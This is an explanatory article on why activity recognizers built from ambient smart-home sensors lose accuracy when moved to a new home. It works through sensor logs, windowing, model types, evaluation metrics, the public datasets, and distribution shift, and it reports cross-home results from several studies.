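# Why smart-home activity recognizers fail outside the homes they were trained in

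## How a smart-home activity recognizer works

A smart-home activity recognizer is a program that identifies what a person is doing at home using sensors fixed to the building and its furniture. It takes a log of motion detectors switching on and doors opening, and outputs a label such as "cooking", "sleeping" or "leaving home". Researchers build these programs mainly for elder care and health monitoring. They favour fixed sensors, called ambient sensors, because few people want a camera in the bedroom and a wearable device only works while someone wears it.

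Most recognizers learn from examples. People live for some weeks or months in a home fitted with sensors, someone marks in the sensor log when each activity began and ended, and a learning algorithm fits a model to the marked log. The model often scores well in that home but far worse in the next one. Much of the problem arises in the ordinary steps that turn sensor readings into activity labels.

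### Sensor events

Here is a short invented morning, leaving out the messages for sensors that switch off again:

| Time | Sensor | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 06:58:02 | bedroom motion | ON |
| 06:58:09 | hallway motion | ON |
| 06:58:15 | kitchen motion | ON |
| 06:58:24 | fridge door | OPEN |

Each row is a sensor event, a triple of time, sensor and state. In *DomusFM*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2026) write it as ⟨t, s, σ⟩, where σ is either ON or OFF. Real logs look much like the invented one. For example, *Recognition of Daily Activities of Two Residents in a Smart Home* reproduces an event from 4 November 2010, at 05:40:51.303739, in which sensor M004 turned ON. The label "Bed_to_Toilet" and the word "begin" appear beside it.

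The sensors send a message only when their state changes, as Dahmen, Thomas and colleagues (2017) explain in *Activity Learning as a Foundation for Security Monitoring in Smart Homes*. The log therefore contains many events while somebody makes breakfast, but may contain none for an hour while the same person sits reading. The events also don't identify who triggered them, so in a home with two people or a dog, the log looks the same whoever crossed the hallway. Sensors that measure a continuous quantity need an extra step to turn their readings into events. Fiori and colleagues, for instance, convert a sustained rise in bathroom humidity into the event "hot water running ON".

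### Windows and features

A single sensor event is weak evidence of what a resident is doing. In an example from Fiori and colleagues, hallway motion means something different just after bedroom motion than just after a front-door event. A recognizer therefore assigns one label to each window, a short stretch of the log.

One way to split the log into windows is by number of events. *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports that windows usually contain 20 to 30 events. Each window takes the label of its last event, and the earlier events serve as context. With a window size of four, the invented morning makes one window, and the right label is whatever the resident was doing when the fridge opened. Fiori and colleagues use 30 events and move forward one event at a time, so each new event produces a new label. Neighbouring windows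 then share 29 of their 30 events, which can make a careless test misleading. The alternative is to split the log by time, often into 60-second windows. The four invented events fall within 22 seconds, so one such window could hold them all.

Neither windows with a fixed number of events nor windows of a fixed duration suit every activity. Thirty events might cover two minutes of cooking or most of a quiet night, and a one-minute window can easily contain no events. Srivatsa P and Plötz (2023) point out in *Know Thy Neighbors* that walking out of the house takes about five seconds while sleep can take ten hours, and conclude that no single window length captures all activities well.

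Some windows also span two activities. If "cooking" began with the kitchen motion, two of the four events in the window belong to cooking and the other two to getting out of bed. *LastAct* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a window's purity as the share of its events that belong to the latest activity, which here is 50%. Many published experiments avoid the problem by cutting the log at the annotated start and end of each activity, so that every window is pure. A program running live in a home can't do this because it has no annotations.

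Many learning algorithms need the window as a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. The baseline list that Bouchabou and colleagues describe contains the times of the first and last events, the duration, and a count of events for each sensor. A home with 34 sensors gives 37 numbers. The invented home has four sensors and gives seven: 06:58:02, 06:58:24, 22 seconds, and a count of 1 for each sensor. Refinements give less weight to older events, or to events from sensors that seldom fire with the last sensor to fire in the window.

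Each count in the list belongs to one sensor in one home. The counts also don't show the order in which the sensors fired. A resident who took something from the fridge and carried it back to bed would produce the same four counts of one.

### From features to a label

Naive Bayes is about the simplest model in use. It scores each activity *a* by how common that activity is and how well it fits each feature *x*:

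P(a | x₁, …, x_d) ∝ P(a) × P(x₁ | a) × … × P(x_d | a)

The recognizer chooses the activity with the largest product as the label. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products turns the scores into probabilities. *Inferring Human Activity in Mobile Devices by Computing Multiple Contexts* presents the same rule in this form for phone data.

For example, suppose 60% of the labelled windows are sleeping and 5% are cooking. During sleeping windows, the bedroom sensor fires 90% of the time, the hallway sensor 10%, the kitchen sensor 2% and the fridge sensor 1%. During cooking windows, the same sensors fire 20%, 30%, 95% and 50% of the time. All four sensors fired in the invented window, so sleeping scores 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.000011, and cooking scores 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.0014. The recognizer labels the window as cooking because that score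 is roughly 130 times higher, even though sleeping is twelve times as common.

The rule is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of each other within a given activity. Kitchen motion and fridge door openings tend to occur together, so the model counts much of the same evidence twice. The bigger problem for use in other homes is that the ten percentages come from counts in one home's log, so they describe that resident's habits as much as they describe cooking.

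A hidden Markov model takes the order of activities into account. Like naive Bayes, it has a table of how likely each sensor reading is during each activity. It also has a table of how likely each activity is to follow each other activity. For example, sleeping is often followed by using the toilet but rarely by washing dishes. Given a sequence of readings, the Viterbi algorithm uses both tables to find the most probable sequence of activities. The activities are "hidden" because the log contains only the readings. In the invented morning, the label would switch from sleeping to cooking once a change of activity became more probable than the fridge being opened during sleep. However, in this model each activity depends only on the one directly before it.

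Neural sequence models can use more of the past. A recurrent neural network holds a list of numbers, its hidden state, and at each event it computes a new list from the event and the old list. Training adjusts this computation until the list leads to the right label. The most common type here, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), adds gates that control how much of the old list is kept at each step, so that an event early in the window can still affect the label at the end. Such a network can treat hallway motion differently after an event in the bedroom than after one at the front door, without anyone designing a feature for it.

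How much this helps depends on the home. *On Multi-resident Activity Recognition in Ambient Smart-Homes* (Tran, Zhang and Karunanithi, 2018) compared these sequence models in three two-resident homes, scoring how often a model labelled both residents' activities correctly at the same moment. In a university apartment, a gated recurrent network scored 83.7% and a hidden Markov model 56.6%. In another home, the network scored 76.8% and the Markov model 75.1%. The apartment's test set covered a single day, so the size of the gap there warrants some caution.

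### The purpose behind the movement

In the invented morning, the sensors detected movement in three rooms and a door opening, but none detected cooking. The same four events would also fit someone getting a glass of milk or checking the shelves before writing a shopping list. Bouchabou and colleagues give a similar example in which the front door opens and "leaving home" is the obvious label, but the resident has only gone to the door to talk to someone.

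The label is an inferred intention in the sense that the log records movement and the system adds the movement's purpose. *Computational State Space Models for Activity and Intention Recognition* (Krüger, Nyolt and colleagues, 2014) uses explicit models of human behaviour to recognize intentions as well as activities. The recognizers described above are much cruder. They have no representation of a goal, only a learned association between patterns of events and a word that happens to name one.

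The association depends heavily on location. *Discovering Human Activities from Binary Data in Smart Homes* adopts the common working assumption that activities are closely tied to locations, with cooking mostly in the kitchen and sleeping mostly in the bedroom. This holds on most days in most homes. Finer distinctions, such as between cooking and clearing up, come from the people who labelled the training log, and the algorithm learns how movement in that home matched their labels.

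### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of windows, or of time, that receives the right label. It is easy to understand, but a useless program can score well on it. If a ten-hour log contains 540 minutes of sleep, 40 minutes of cooking and 20 minutes in the bathroom, a program that labels every minute "sleeping" is right for 540 of 600 minutes, an accuracy of 90%, even though it never detects cooking or bathroom use.

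The F1 score makes this visible because it is calculated separately for each activity. Precision is the share of minutes labelled "cooking" that were cooking. Recall is the share of actual cooking minutes that got the label. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is zero for an activity that the program never finds. Macro F1 is the average over activities, so 20 minutes in the bathroom count as much as nine hours of sleep. The program that always answers "sleeping" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 on sleep, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 is zero for the other two activities, so its macro F1 is 0.32.

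Another program might find all the cooking and bathroom time but mislabel an hour of sleep, half of it as cooking and half as bathroom. Its accuracy is also 90%, and its macro F1 is 0.75.

Papers often report a weighted F1 instead, in which each activity counts in proportion to its share of the data. Bouchabou and colleagues recommend weighted measures for unbalanced data, and Fiori and colleagues use weighted F1 for their results. But sleep then determines most of the score, so the program that always answers "sleeping" gets 0.85. F1 scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

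### The public test homes

A handful of homes supply the data for most of this research. Many are part of the collection of the Center for Advanced Studies in Adaptive Systems (CASAS) at Washington State University, which now offers recordings from 189 homes, made between 2007 and 2024 (CASAS, 2025). The most used are Aruba, Milan, Cairo and Kyoto. Kyoto is an on-campus apartment with several numbered recordings. The ARAS data come from two other homes, which Alemdar, Ertan and colleagues describe in *ARAS Human Activity Datasets in Multiple Homes with Multiple Residents*. The CASAS figures in the table come from Srivatsa P and Plötz, and the ARAS figures come from Alemdar and colleagues.

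| Home | Residents | Sensors | Activity labels | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | 1 | 39 | 12 | 219 |
| Milan | 1 and a pet | 33 | 16 | 82 |
| Cairo | 2 and a pet | 27 | 13 | 56 |
| Kyoto7 | 2 | 58 | 13 | 46 |
| Kyoto8 | 2 | 61 | 12 | 58 |
| ARAS House A | 2 | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| ARAS House B | 2 | 20 | 27 | 30 |

Even these basic facts vary between sources. *TRACE* (2026) gives 62 days for Kyoto7. *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (2026) gives 11 activities for Aruba, perhaps because it leaves out "Other", the label for time not assigned to any activity. CASAS lists two residents in Milan and more than two in Cairo. Counting pets as residents would explain why these numbers differ from those in other sources.

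The homes differ in their residents and sensors as well as their size. Aruba's resident was an elderly woman whose children and grandchildren visited regularly, according to *Integrating Temporal Context into Streaming Data for Human Activity Recognition* (2026). Two 25-year-old men shared ARAS House A, and a married couple lived in House B. The CASAS homes rely mainly on motion and door sensors, and most of the motion sensors cover a circle only a metre across. The ARAS homes have pressure mats or force sensors under beds and couches, a temperature sensor near the oven and an infrared receiver near the television, so "watching TV" has a nearly dedicated sensor.

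The datasets were also labelled differently. According to CASAS, an outside annotator labelled the data from Aruba, Milan and Cairo. In the ARAS homes, residents pressed a button on a screen whenever they started an activity, and the researchers assumed that it lasted until the next press. Both methods produce errors. Bouchabou and colleagues print an excerpt from the Milan log in which "Read" has no end marker and "Kitchen Activity" has no start marker.

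Some homes are harder than others, even for a recognizer trained in them. Srivatsa P and Plötz trained the same kind of plain LSTM separately in each CASAS home and tested it on later data from that home. It reached an F1 of 83.7 out of 100 in Aruba and 30.6 in Milan. They attribute such differences partly to the amount of data, since Aruba's log has about four times as many sensor activations as Milan's. Accuracy also varies from day to day within a home. A hidden Markov model that Alemdar and colleagues tested in House B averaged 76.2% accuracy over the month, but its daily accuracy ranged from 31.1% to 96.7%.

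The home that supplies a recognizer's labelled training data is the source home, and the new home where it has to work is the target home. Even if the residents of both homes have the same habits, the target home's data may not fit the recognizer's input. With the baseline features, a recognizer trained in Aruba takes 42 numbers for each window, three for time and one for each of 39 sensors, but Milan's log provides only 36.

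## What changes when the home changes

Deleting six of Aruba's 42 numbers would let its recognizer run on Milan's log, but its labels would still be poor, because the fourth count might come from a kitchen sensor in one home and a hallway sensor in the other. Even if someone matched the sensors by hand, the two residents would still live differently, and the annotations would still use different definitions of activities. Each of these differences damages a different part of the model and takes different information to repair.

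Let x stand for the features of a window and y for its activity. Cook, Feuz and Krishnan, in *Transfer Learning for Activity Recognition*, describe a recognition problem by four things:

- the feature space, meaning the list of numbers that make up x
- P(x), the probability of each combination of readings
- the label set, meaning the activities that y can be
- the function that assigns labels to readings, which they also write as P(y | x)

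Naive Bayes builds P(y | x) out of an activity's frequency, P(y), and its fit with the readings, P(x | y). The same two quantities determine how often each reading occurs:

P(x) = Σ P(y) × P(x | y), summed over all activities y

So if the feature space and label set stay fixed, P(x) can't change unless P(y) or P(x | y) does.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes covariate shift to the selection of training data by its features. For example, if an annotator labelled only the daytime hours of a log, the training data would lack night-time readings, but the right label for any given reading would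 stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the two definitions can overlap, because the definition of covariate shift usually doesn't specify whether P(y) and P(x | y) change. A move to another home rarely fits either definition neatly.

### Sensors without a counterpart

A sensor's identifier is an arbitrary code. *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Thukral, Dhekane and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which M007 is a bedroom motion sensor, but another installer could put M007 in the garage. In Cook and colleagues' terms, the feature space changes with the home, and the recognizer's table of P(x | y) has no entries for the new sensors.

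The number of sensors varies widely between homes. Bouchabou and colleagues list homes with as few as 14, and an apartment called Orange4Home with 236. The types of sensor also vary. According to Thukral and colleagues, Cairo has only motion and temperature sensors, whereas Kyoto7 also has sensors on doors, household items, light switches, a burner and the hot and cold water. A recognizer that learned to detect cooking from the burner sensor would have no equivalent sensor to use in Cairo.

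Even sensors of the same type may not match one-to-one between homes. *Machine Learning Techniques for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) describes a small home whose bedroom doubles as an office. The single sensor in that room corresponds to both the bedroom sensor and the office sensor in a larger home. Pairing it with only one of them ignores the room's other use.

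The usual first step is to replace each sensor's identifier with a description. Fiori and colleagues describe the sensor by household item, sensor type and room. Thukral and colleagues turn "M007 ON" into "motion sensor in bedroom fired with value ON". The inputs then mean roughly the same thing in both homes, at least in the details the description covers.

### The same act, a different trail of events

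Suppose both logs now use room names, and a resident walks from bed to the kitchen. In one home, four motion sensors cover the route and each sends an ON and an OFF, for eight events in total. In the other, a single hallway sensor sends two. A 30-event window could hold nearly four such walks in the first home and fifteen in the second. The counts, the duration and the amount of context in the window all differ, although the resident did the same thing. The building and its equipment cause this change in P(x | y).

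*TRACE* adjusts for differences in how often sensors fire by changing the number of events in each window. It uses 30 events for the CASAS homes, 40 for Orange4Home and 20 for two homes with sparser sensors, so that the windows cover roughly similar lengths of time. It also uses 20 events for a recognizer trained in Milan and installed in a studio apartment, because the studio's sensors fired at a different rate.

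Changing the window length can't compensate for every difference between homes. Aruba and Milan are single-storey homes, Kyoto7 has two storeys and Cairo three, so a trip to the kitchen may include stairs in one home but not in another. Rooms also serve different purposes. Ye and colleagues note that the sleeping and leisure areas may overlap in a crowded urban home. Someone moving near the bed in the evening could then as easily be watching television as going to sleep, and the description "motion sensor in bedroom" no longer distinguishes the two.

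### Different proportions and different habits

Two homes could have identical sensors and floor plans and still need different models. In a hypothetical source home, the resident eats at the dining table and often does desk work there too. A sensor at the table fires in 80% of the time windows spent eating and 60% of those spent on desk work. Among windows of these two activities, eating outnumbers work by 3 to 1. When the sensor fires, naive Bayes restricted to these activities scores eating at 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and work at 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the probability of eating is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%.

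The next resident works from home, and the ratio of eating to work is 1 to 3. The scores become 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for eating and 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 for work, so the probability of eating is 0.20 / 0.65, or 31%. Only P(y) has changed, so this is a pure label shift.

Now suppose this resident also usually eats on the sofa, so the table sensor fires in only 10% of eating windows. The score for eating falls to 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and its probability to about 5%. P(x | y) has now changed as well. The table adds a home where only the eating place differs, and shows how often the sensor fires across all windows.

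| Home | Eating to work | Fires during eating | Fires during work | Fires overall | Chance of eating when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source home | 3 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% | 80% |
| More desk work | 1 to 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 65% | 31% |
| More desk work, meals on the sofa | 1 to 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 47.5% | 5% |
| Meals on the sofa only | 3 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 22.5% | 33% |

A recognizer from the source home gives 80% in all four.

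The proportions of activities in real logs differ by a similar amount. Thukral and colleagues count 257 instances of "Eating" and 171 of "Work" in Aruba. The nearest labels in Milan are "Dining Room Activity", with 22 instances, and "Desk Activity", with 54. With these proportions and the firing rates of 0.8 for eating and 0.6 for work, the chance that the resident is eating when the sensor fires would be 67% in Aruba and 35% in Milan.

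People also do the same activity in different ways. Cook and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to recognize cooking by American students in dormitories but has training data from grandmothers in India. The students mostly heat frozen snacks in a microwave, while the grandmothers cook elaborate meals. Both are cooking, but few of the sensor events would be the same. The order of activities matters too. If the source resident showered before breakfast and the new one showers after it, a hidden Markov model trained on the source resident will give the correct labels a lower probability.

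A recognizer that uses the time of day as a feature also learns when its residents usually do each activity. These habits vary, and Ye and colleagues mention morning and evening coffee drinkers, and early and late sleepers. *A generalized approach to label shift* offers a way to formalize this. If z is the hour, the probability of each activity at a given hour, P(y | z), changes between residents, while the remaining readings keep the same distribution once the activity and the hour are known. For example, making coffee at 8 p.m. still triggers the kitchen sensors. This is a milder problem than meals on the sofa, which change the readings during the activity itself.

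### What the labels cover

Milan's 22 instances of "Dining Room Activity" come from nearly three months of recordings, so they can't include all of its resident's meals. The resident may have usually eaten somewhere else, or the annotator may have labeled most meals "Kitchen Activity", which has 554 instances. An apparent change in activity proportions between homes may therefore partly reflect different habits or different label definitions, and we can't tell which from the counts.

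Bouchabou and colleagues complain that every dataset has its own list of activities. To test a recognizer across homes, researchers translate these lists into a shared one, which hides some of the disagreement between them. In *TRACE*, "Dining Room Activity" becomes "Eat" and "Desk Activity" becomes "Work". But "Work" also includes "Wash Dishes" and "Housekeeping" from Aruba and "Chores" from Milan, while "Study" from Kyoto7 becomes "Other". A recognizer trained in Aruba will therefore learn to label some activity at the kitchen sink as "Work". If Milan's annotator counted washing up as "Kitchen Activity", the same act there is labeled "Cook" in the shared list.

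"Other", the label for leftover activities, also covers different things in different homes. Thukral and colleagues point out that in the Cairo dataset it includes waking up, which happens near the bed, whereas in Kyoto7 it includes studying and washing the bathtub.

Formally, the label set has changed. Translating the labels makes their names match, but P(x | y) for "Work" still differs between homes because the word covers different acts. Two residents with the same habits would show this difference if different people annotated their logs.

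### Which information repairs which difference

An installer can learn about a new home from its floor plan and sensor list, from an unlabelled log, or from labels and conversations with the resident.

| Difference between homes | What changes | Floor plan and sensor list | Unlabelled log | Labels or questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor names and numbers | Feature space | Repair most of it | Can suggest matches | Can confirm matches |
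| Layout and sensor density | P(x \| y), and so P(x) | Repair part of it | Shows how often sensors fire | Show which readings go with which activity |
| Proportions of activities | P(y) | No help | Repairs it if P(x \| y) is unchanged | Repair it |
| Place, order and hour of activities | P(x \| y) and the order of y | No help | May show that something changed | Repair it |
| Definitions of activities | Label set, or the meaning of y | No help | No help | Repair it |

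None of these sources can replace a sensor that the new home doesn't have.

A floor plan is relatively easy to obtain. The method of Thukral and colleagues needs it only once for each home, along with the types and positions of the sensors, and trains without logs from the target home. It assumes that the training and target homes have the same or similar activities. Liu and colleagues warn that a plan may be unavailable, that sensor records may be incomplete and that people move sensors. People also move furniture. In an example from Bouchabou and colleagues, a motion sensor above a bed no longer detects the bed's use after the bed is moved elsewhere in the room. Even a perfect plan would show where the dining table is, but not what the resident does there.

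An unlabelled log gives P(x) directly. If P(x | y) is the same as in the source home, that is enough to work out the new proportions. Write q for the share of windows in which the table sensor fires and π for the unknown share of eating:

q = 0.8π + 0.6(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.6) / 0.2

In the home with more desk work, the sensor fires in 65% of the windows. The formula gives π = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, which matches the true ratio of 1 to 3, without any labeled windows from that home. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) states the general result that, under label shift, the target home's P(x) determines its P(y | x). The same holds under covariate shift, as long as every reading in the target home also occurs in the source data.

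However, the two firing rates differ by only 0.2, so an error of five percentage points in q moves the estimated share of eating by 25 points. If the sensor fired equally often during both activities, q would be the same whatever the share of eating, and the log could not be used to estimate that share. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes a general version of the requirement that the rates differ. The activities' distributions of readings must be linearly independent, meaning that no activity's distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

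The method fails when the resident eats on the sofa. In that case, the sensor fires in 47.5% of the windows, and the formula gives π = −0.625. A share can't be negative, so the installer learns that something other than the proportions has changed, but can't tell what from the log. The resident might eat or work elsewhere, or the sensor might be missing people who are sitting at the table.

Sometimes there is no warning. In a hypothetical home, eating outnumbers work 3 to 1, as in the source home, but the sensor fires in 60% of the eating windows and 80% of the work windows. Overall it fires in 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 65% of windows, the same as in the home with more desk work. But when it fires, the chance that the resident is eating is 69% in this home and 31% in the other. A longer log would not separate the two homes, and more sensors would not fully solve the problem, because a model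 fits any unlabelled log equally well if "eating" and "work" are swapped throughout it. We can only rule out one of the two versions by assuming something about the resident.

For the same reason, an installer can't use the log alone to check whether the recognizer is working. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* states that accuracy in the target setting is impossible to estimate without assumptions about the shift. A program that answered "eating" whenever the table sensor fired would be right 69% of those times in one home and 31% in the other, even though the sensor's firing rate is 65% in both.

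A little information from the resident helps a lot. If the sensor fired during only one of five labelled meals, the old figure of 0.8 would already be hard to believe, because it would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time. Asking "Where do you usually eat?" might achieve as much without any labelling. Questions about definitions, like whether a snack at the counter counts as a meal, can go to whoever will use the output, such as a carer.

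The studio apartment in *TRACE* had nearly the same problem as the invented home, because its only table was in the dining area. Two people connected with the research team each lived there for about a day. The researchers gave the system a description of each person's routines, based on a questionnaire. The F1 scores with these descriptions were 44 out of 100 for work and 39 for eating, compared with 0 and 16 without them. The test included only five periods of work and eight meals, so the exact figures mean little, but both scores were higher with the descriptions, as the dining-table calculation would predict. They were still low, so knowing a person's routine did not remove most of the confusion.

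Researchers have mostly tried to avoid such questions. Cook and colleagues reviewed transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned in source homes, and found that work on ambient sensors almost always assumed labelled data in the source home and none in the target home. They attribute this to the appeal of a recognizer that engineers can train in advance and install anywhere. But a change of habits is hardest to detect when there are no labels from the target home.

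### Why more source data does not help

More data from the source home makes the recognizer's estimates more precise, but only for that home. The standard error of the 0.8 firing rate is 0.04 with 100 independent eating windows and 0.004 with 10,000. In the home where the resident eats on the sofa, the rate is 0.1, so the recognizer's estimate is off by about 0.7 in either case. A larger or more flexible model trained on the same log has the same limit, because records of the source resident's meals don't show where the new resident sits.

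Data from additional homes is more useful because it can show that people eat in different places, but it still doesn't identify a particular resident's habit. If the table sensor fires in 80% of eating windows in half of the training homes and 10% in the other half, a recognizer that pools equal amounts of data from each home will learn a rate of 45%, which is wrong for all of them. A better model could represent both habits and treat the sensor as weak evidence until it had data on the new resident's meals.

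## How much accuracy is lost in a new home

A recognizer trained on data from several homes could still do well in a new one if habits differed only a little. Cook (2012) reported in *Learning Setting-Generalized Activity Models for Smart Spaces* that recognizers can learn models of common activities that span several settings and types of resident.

A model that works across several homes may still fail in a new one. If researchers pool the homes' logs, train the model on part of the pool and test it on the rest, every home supplies both training and test data, so the model is never tested on a new home.

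Holding out a whole dataset for scoring is a stricter test, but a new dataset is not always a new home. The numbered Kyoto recordings all come from one apartment, so if only one is held out, the training data may still include others from the same rooms. In that case, the test measures accuracy on a new recording from a familiar apartment. Suppose five such tests averaged 70% and six tests in new homes averaged 40%. The overall average would be 54%, which is 14 points higher than the average for new homes.

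Self-labelling is another way to try to adapt a model to a new home. The model labels the new home's log and then trains on those labels. This can help if most of the first labels are right, but it can't correct a consistent mistake. In the earlier example of the resident who eats on the sofa, a recognizer from the source home would label the time at the table "eating", and retraining would only make it more confident in that label.

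### Three recognizers in three homes

Detailed figures for moves between homes come from *TRACE*, which presents a new recognizer built around a language model. For comparison, the researchers trained three existing recognizers in Aruba, Milan and Kyoto7, and tested each one in all three homes:

- E-FCN is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a window to pick up short patterns of events.
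- DeepCASAS is an LSTM that reads the window both forwards and backwards.
- TDOST, the method of Thukral and colleagues, describes each sensor event in words and passes the descriptions to a similar LSTM.

For the in-home tests, the researchers held out a continuous block of 20 days, trained on the remaining data, and repeated this with two other blocks. By their count, this left about 199 days for training and validation in Aruba, 63 in Milan and 42 in Kyoto7. Each window started 10 events after the previous one. The researchers converted the labels to a timeline and measured the share of time that was labeled correctly.

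When trained and tested in the same home, E-FCN scored 84.6%, DeepCASAS 88.6% and TDOST 86.9% in Aruba. In Milan, they scored only 16.1%, 15.7% and 14.7%. In Kyoto7, E-FCN scored 31.2% and DeepCASAS 19.3%. The next table gives accuracy for all six combinations of a source home and a different target home.

| Trained in | Tested in | E-FCN | DeepCASAS | TDOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | Aruba | 30.4% | 24.9% | 28.2% |
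| Kyoto7 | Aruba | 25.6% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Aruba | Milan | 44.1% | 44.5% | 44.2% |
| Kyoto7 | Milan | 39.9% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Aruba | Kyoto7 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 37.5% |
| Milan | Kyoto7 | 28.9% | 37.2% | 16.5% |

Each recognizer was trained in one home and tested in another, across six pairs of homes. The paper's own system, which also uses a description of the resident's routines, scored between 36% and 56%, and none of the others reached 45%.

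The size of the loss depends on the comparison. A recognizer that scores 87% in Aruba drops to 44% when installed in Milan, but part of that drop may be because Milan is a difficult home, where even a recognizer trained on local data does badly. In these experiments, scores vary widely between homes even when a recognizer is trained and tested in the same home. Under those conditions, E-FCN also reached 97% and 96% in the two homes of another public dataset, UCI-ADL.

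A fairer way to measure the loss is to test recognizers in the new home and compare those trained elsewhere with those trained there. In the Aruba home, recognizers trained in the Milan home scored 54 to 64 percentage points lower than those trained in Aruba. The Milan recognizers scored 9 to 14 points higher in Aruba than in Milan, so comparing only their own scores would suggest an improvement.

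*TRACE* does not specify how E-FCN and DeepCASAS matched one home's sensors to another's, so mismatched sensor names may explain some of their loss. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because TDOST avoids the naming problem and its score still fell from 87% to 28% in Aruba when it was trained on data from Milan.

### Which activities are lost

Most of the accuracy lost in Aruba was on two long activities, relaxing and sleeping. When trained on data from Aruba, the three recognizers had F1 scores of 88 to 92 out of 100 for relaxing and 90 to 95 for sleeping. When trained on data from Milan, they scored between 0 and 5 for relaxing. For sleeping, E-FCN scored 32, DeepCASAS 29 and TDOST 0.

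Cooking was the exception for TDOST, whose F1 score fell only from 68 with training data from Aruba to 58 with data from Milan. The other two recognizers' scores fell from above 60 to below 2. TDOST may have done better because people mostly cook in kitchens, and kitchen sensors have similar descriptions in the two homes. Its word descriptions would help less with relaxing, which can happen in several rooms and involves little movement.

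Strangely, the same Milan-trained method scored only 10 for cooking in Milan itself. It must have learned something useful about cooking there to score 58 in Aruba, so poor learning can't fully explain Milan's low in-home scores. Milan's sensor log or labels probably also lower the scores of recognizers tested there.

Scores for sleeping varied even more. *TRACE* also reports a test of TDOST in the studio apartment, again with training data from Milan. TDOST scored 67 for sleeping there, compared with 9 in Milan and 0 in both Aruba and Kyoto7. Its average over all eight activities in the studio was 21, with zeros for eating and working. The studio test was small, so the 67 is rough, but it suggests that a recognizer that works in one new home may not work in another.

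### How the unit of scoring changes the loss

The loss in Aruba looks smaller if every window counts equally, however long it lasts. By that measure, recognizers trained in Aruba score 75% to 78% there. When trained on data from Milan, E-FCN scores 48%, DeepCASAS 35% and TDOST 58%. The loss is therefore 18 to 42 points instead of 54 to 64.

The two measures differ because sensors fire often during some activities and rarely during others. For example, a resident might sleep for eight hours, producing 60 sensor events, and cook for 40 minutes, producing 240. If the recognizer cuts the log into separate windows of 30 events, sleep fills two windows and cooking fills eight. A recognizer that gets all the cooking and none of the sleep right will label 80% of the windows correctly, but only 8% of the 520 minutes.

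In Aruba, TDOST similarly kept most of its ability to detect cooking but could no longer detect sleep at all. Its accuracy was 58% when scored by window but 28% when scored by time. The time score is more relevant to a carer who wants to know how long somebody slept. The window score is better suited to questions such as whether the recognizer interprets busy periods correctly.

The researchers also counted each continuous stretch of an activity once, regardless of its length. By this measure, training on data from Milan gave scores of 45%, 35% and 54% in Aruba, compared with 72% to 74% for local training. The loss was still large, at 20 to 38 points.

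### Why recognizers from Aruba beat local ones in Milan

Recognizers trained in Aruba scored about 44% in Milan, nearly three times as much as those trained in Milan. Both tests used the same eight labels, so the label list can't explain the difference. Neither can good performance on a few long activities such as sleep, because the Aruba recognizers did not do well on them.

The recognizers mostly answered "Other", and their F1 score for that label was about 63. Their F1 scores were between 5 and 8 for sleeping, between 5 and 7 for relaxing, about 7 for cooking, and below 1 for each of the four remaining activities. In a home where "Other" covers 44% of the time, a program that always gave that answer would get almost the same result, with an accuracy of 44% and an F1 of 61 for "Other".

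Training on Aruba's log can lead a recognizer to fall back on "Other" because the label is so common. *Integrating Temporal Context into Streaming Data for Human Activity Recognition* reports that "Other" makes up between 46.4% and 49.5% of recorded events in Aruba and three other homes. When readings fit every activity about equally well, naive Bayes chooses whichever activity is most common in its training data. A neural network trained on the same log can develop a similar bias, because guessing the most common label is the easiest way to be right when the input is unfamiliar.

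The recognizers trained in Milan used "Other" less successfully, with F1 scores of 24 to 26, and gained little elsewhere. *TRACE* attributes much of the difficulty in Milan to long activities with weak sensor signals, especially sleep. One wrong window on a quiet night can leave hours mislabelled. This is consistent with the local recognizers' results in Milan, where they labelled 36% to 37% of the windows correctly but only 15% to 16% of the recorded time.

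The advantage of the Aruba recognizers disappears when the average excludes "Other". The next table shows the averages without "Other" for every combination of homes, using the F1 scores that *TRACE* reports for each activity. Rows that involve Kyoto7 average five named activities, and the rest average seven.

| Tested in | Trained in | E-FCN | DeepCASAS | TDOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | Aruba | 50.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
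| Aruba | Milan | 5.8 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Aruba | Kyoto7 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Milan | Milan | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Milan | Aruba | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Milan | Kyoto7 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Kyoto7 | Kyoto7 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| Kyoto7 | Aruba | 8.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Kyoto7 | Milan | 4.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

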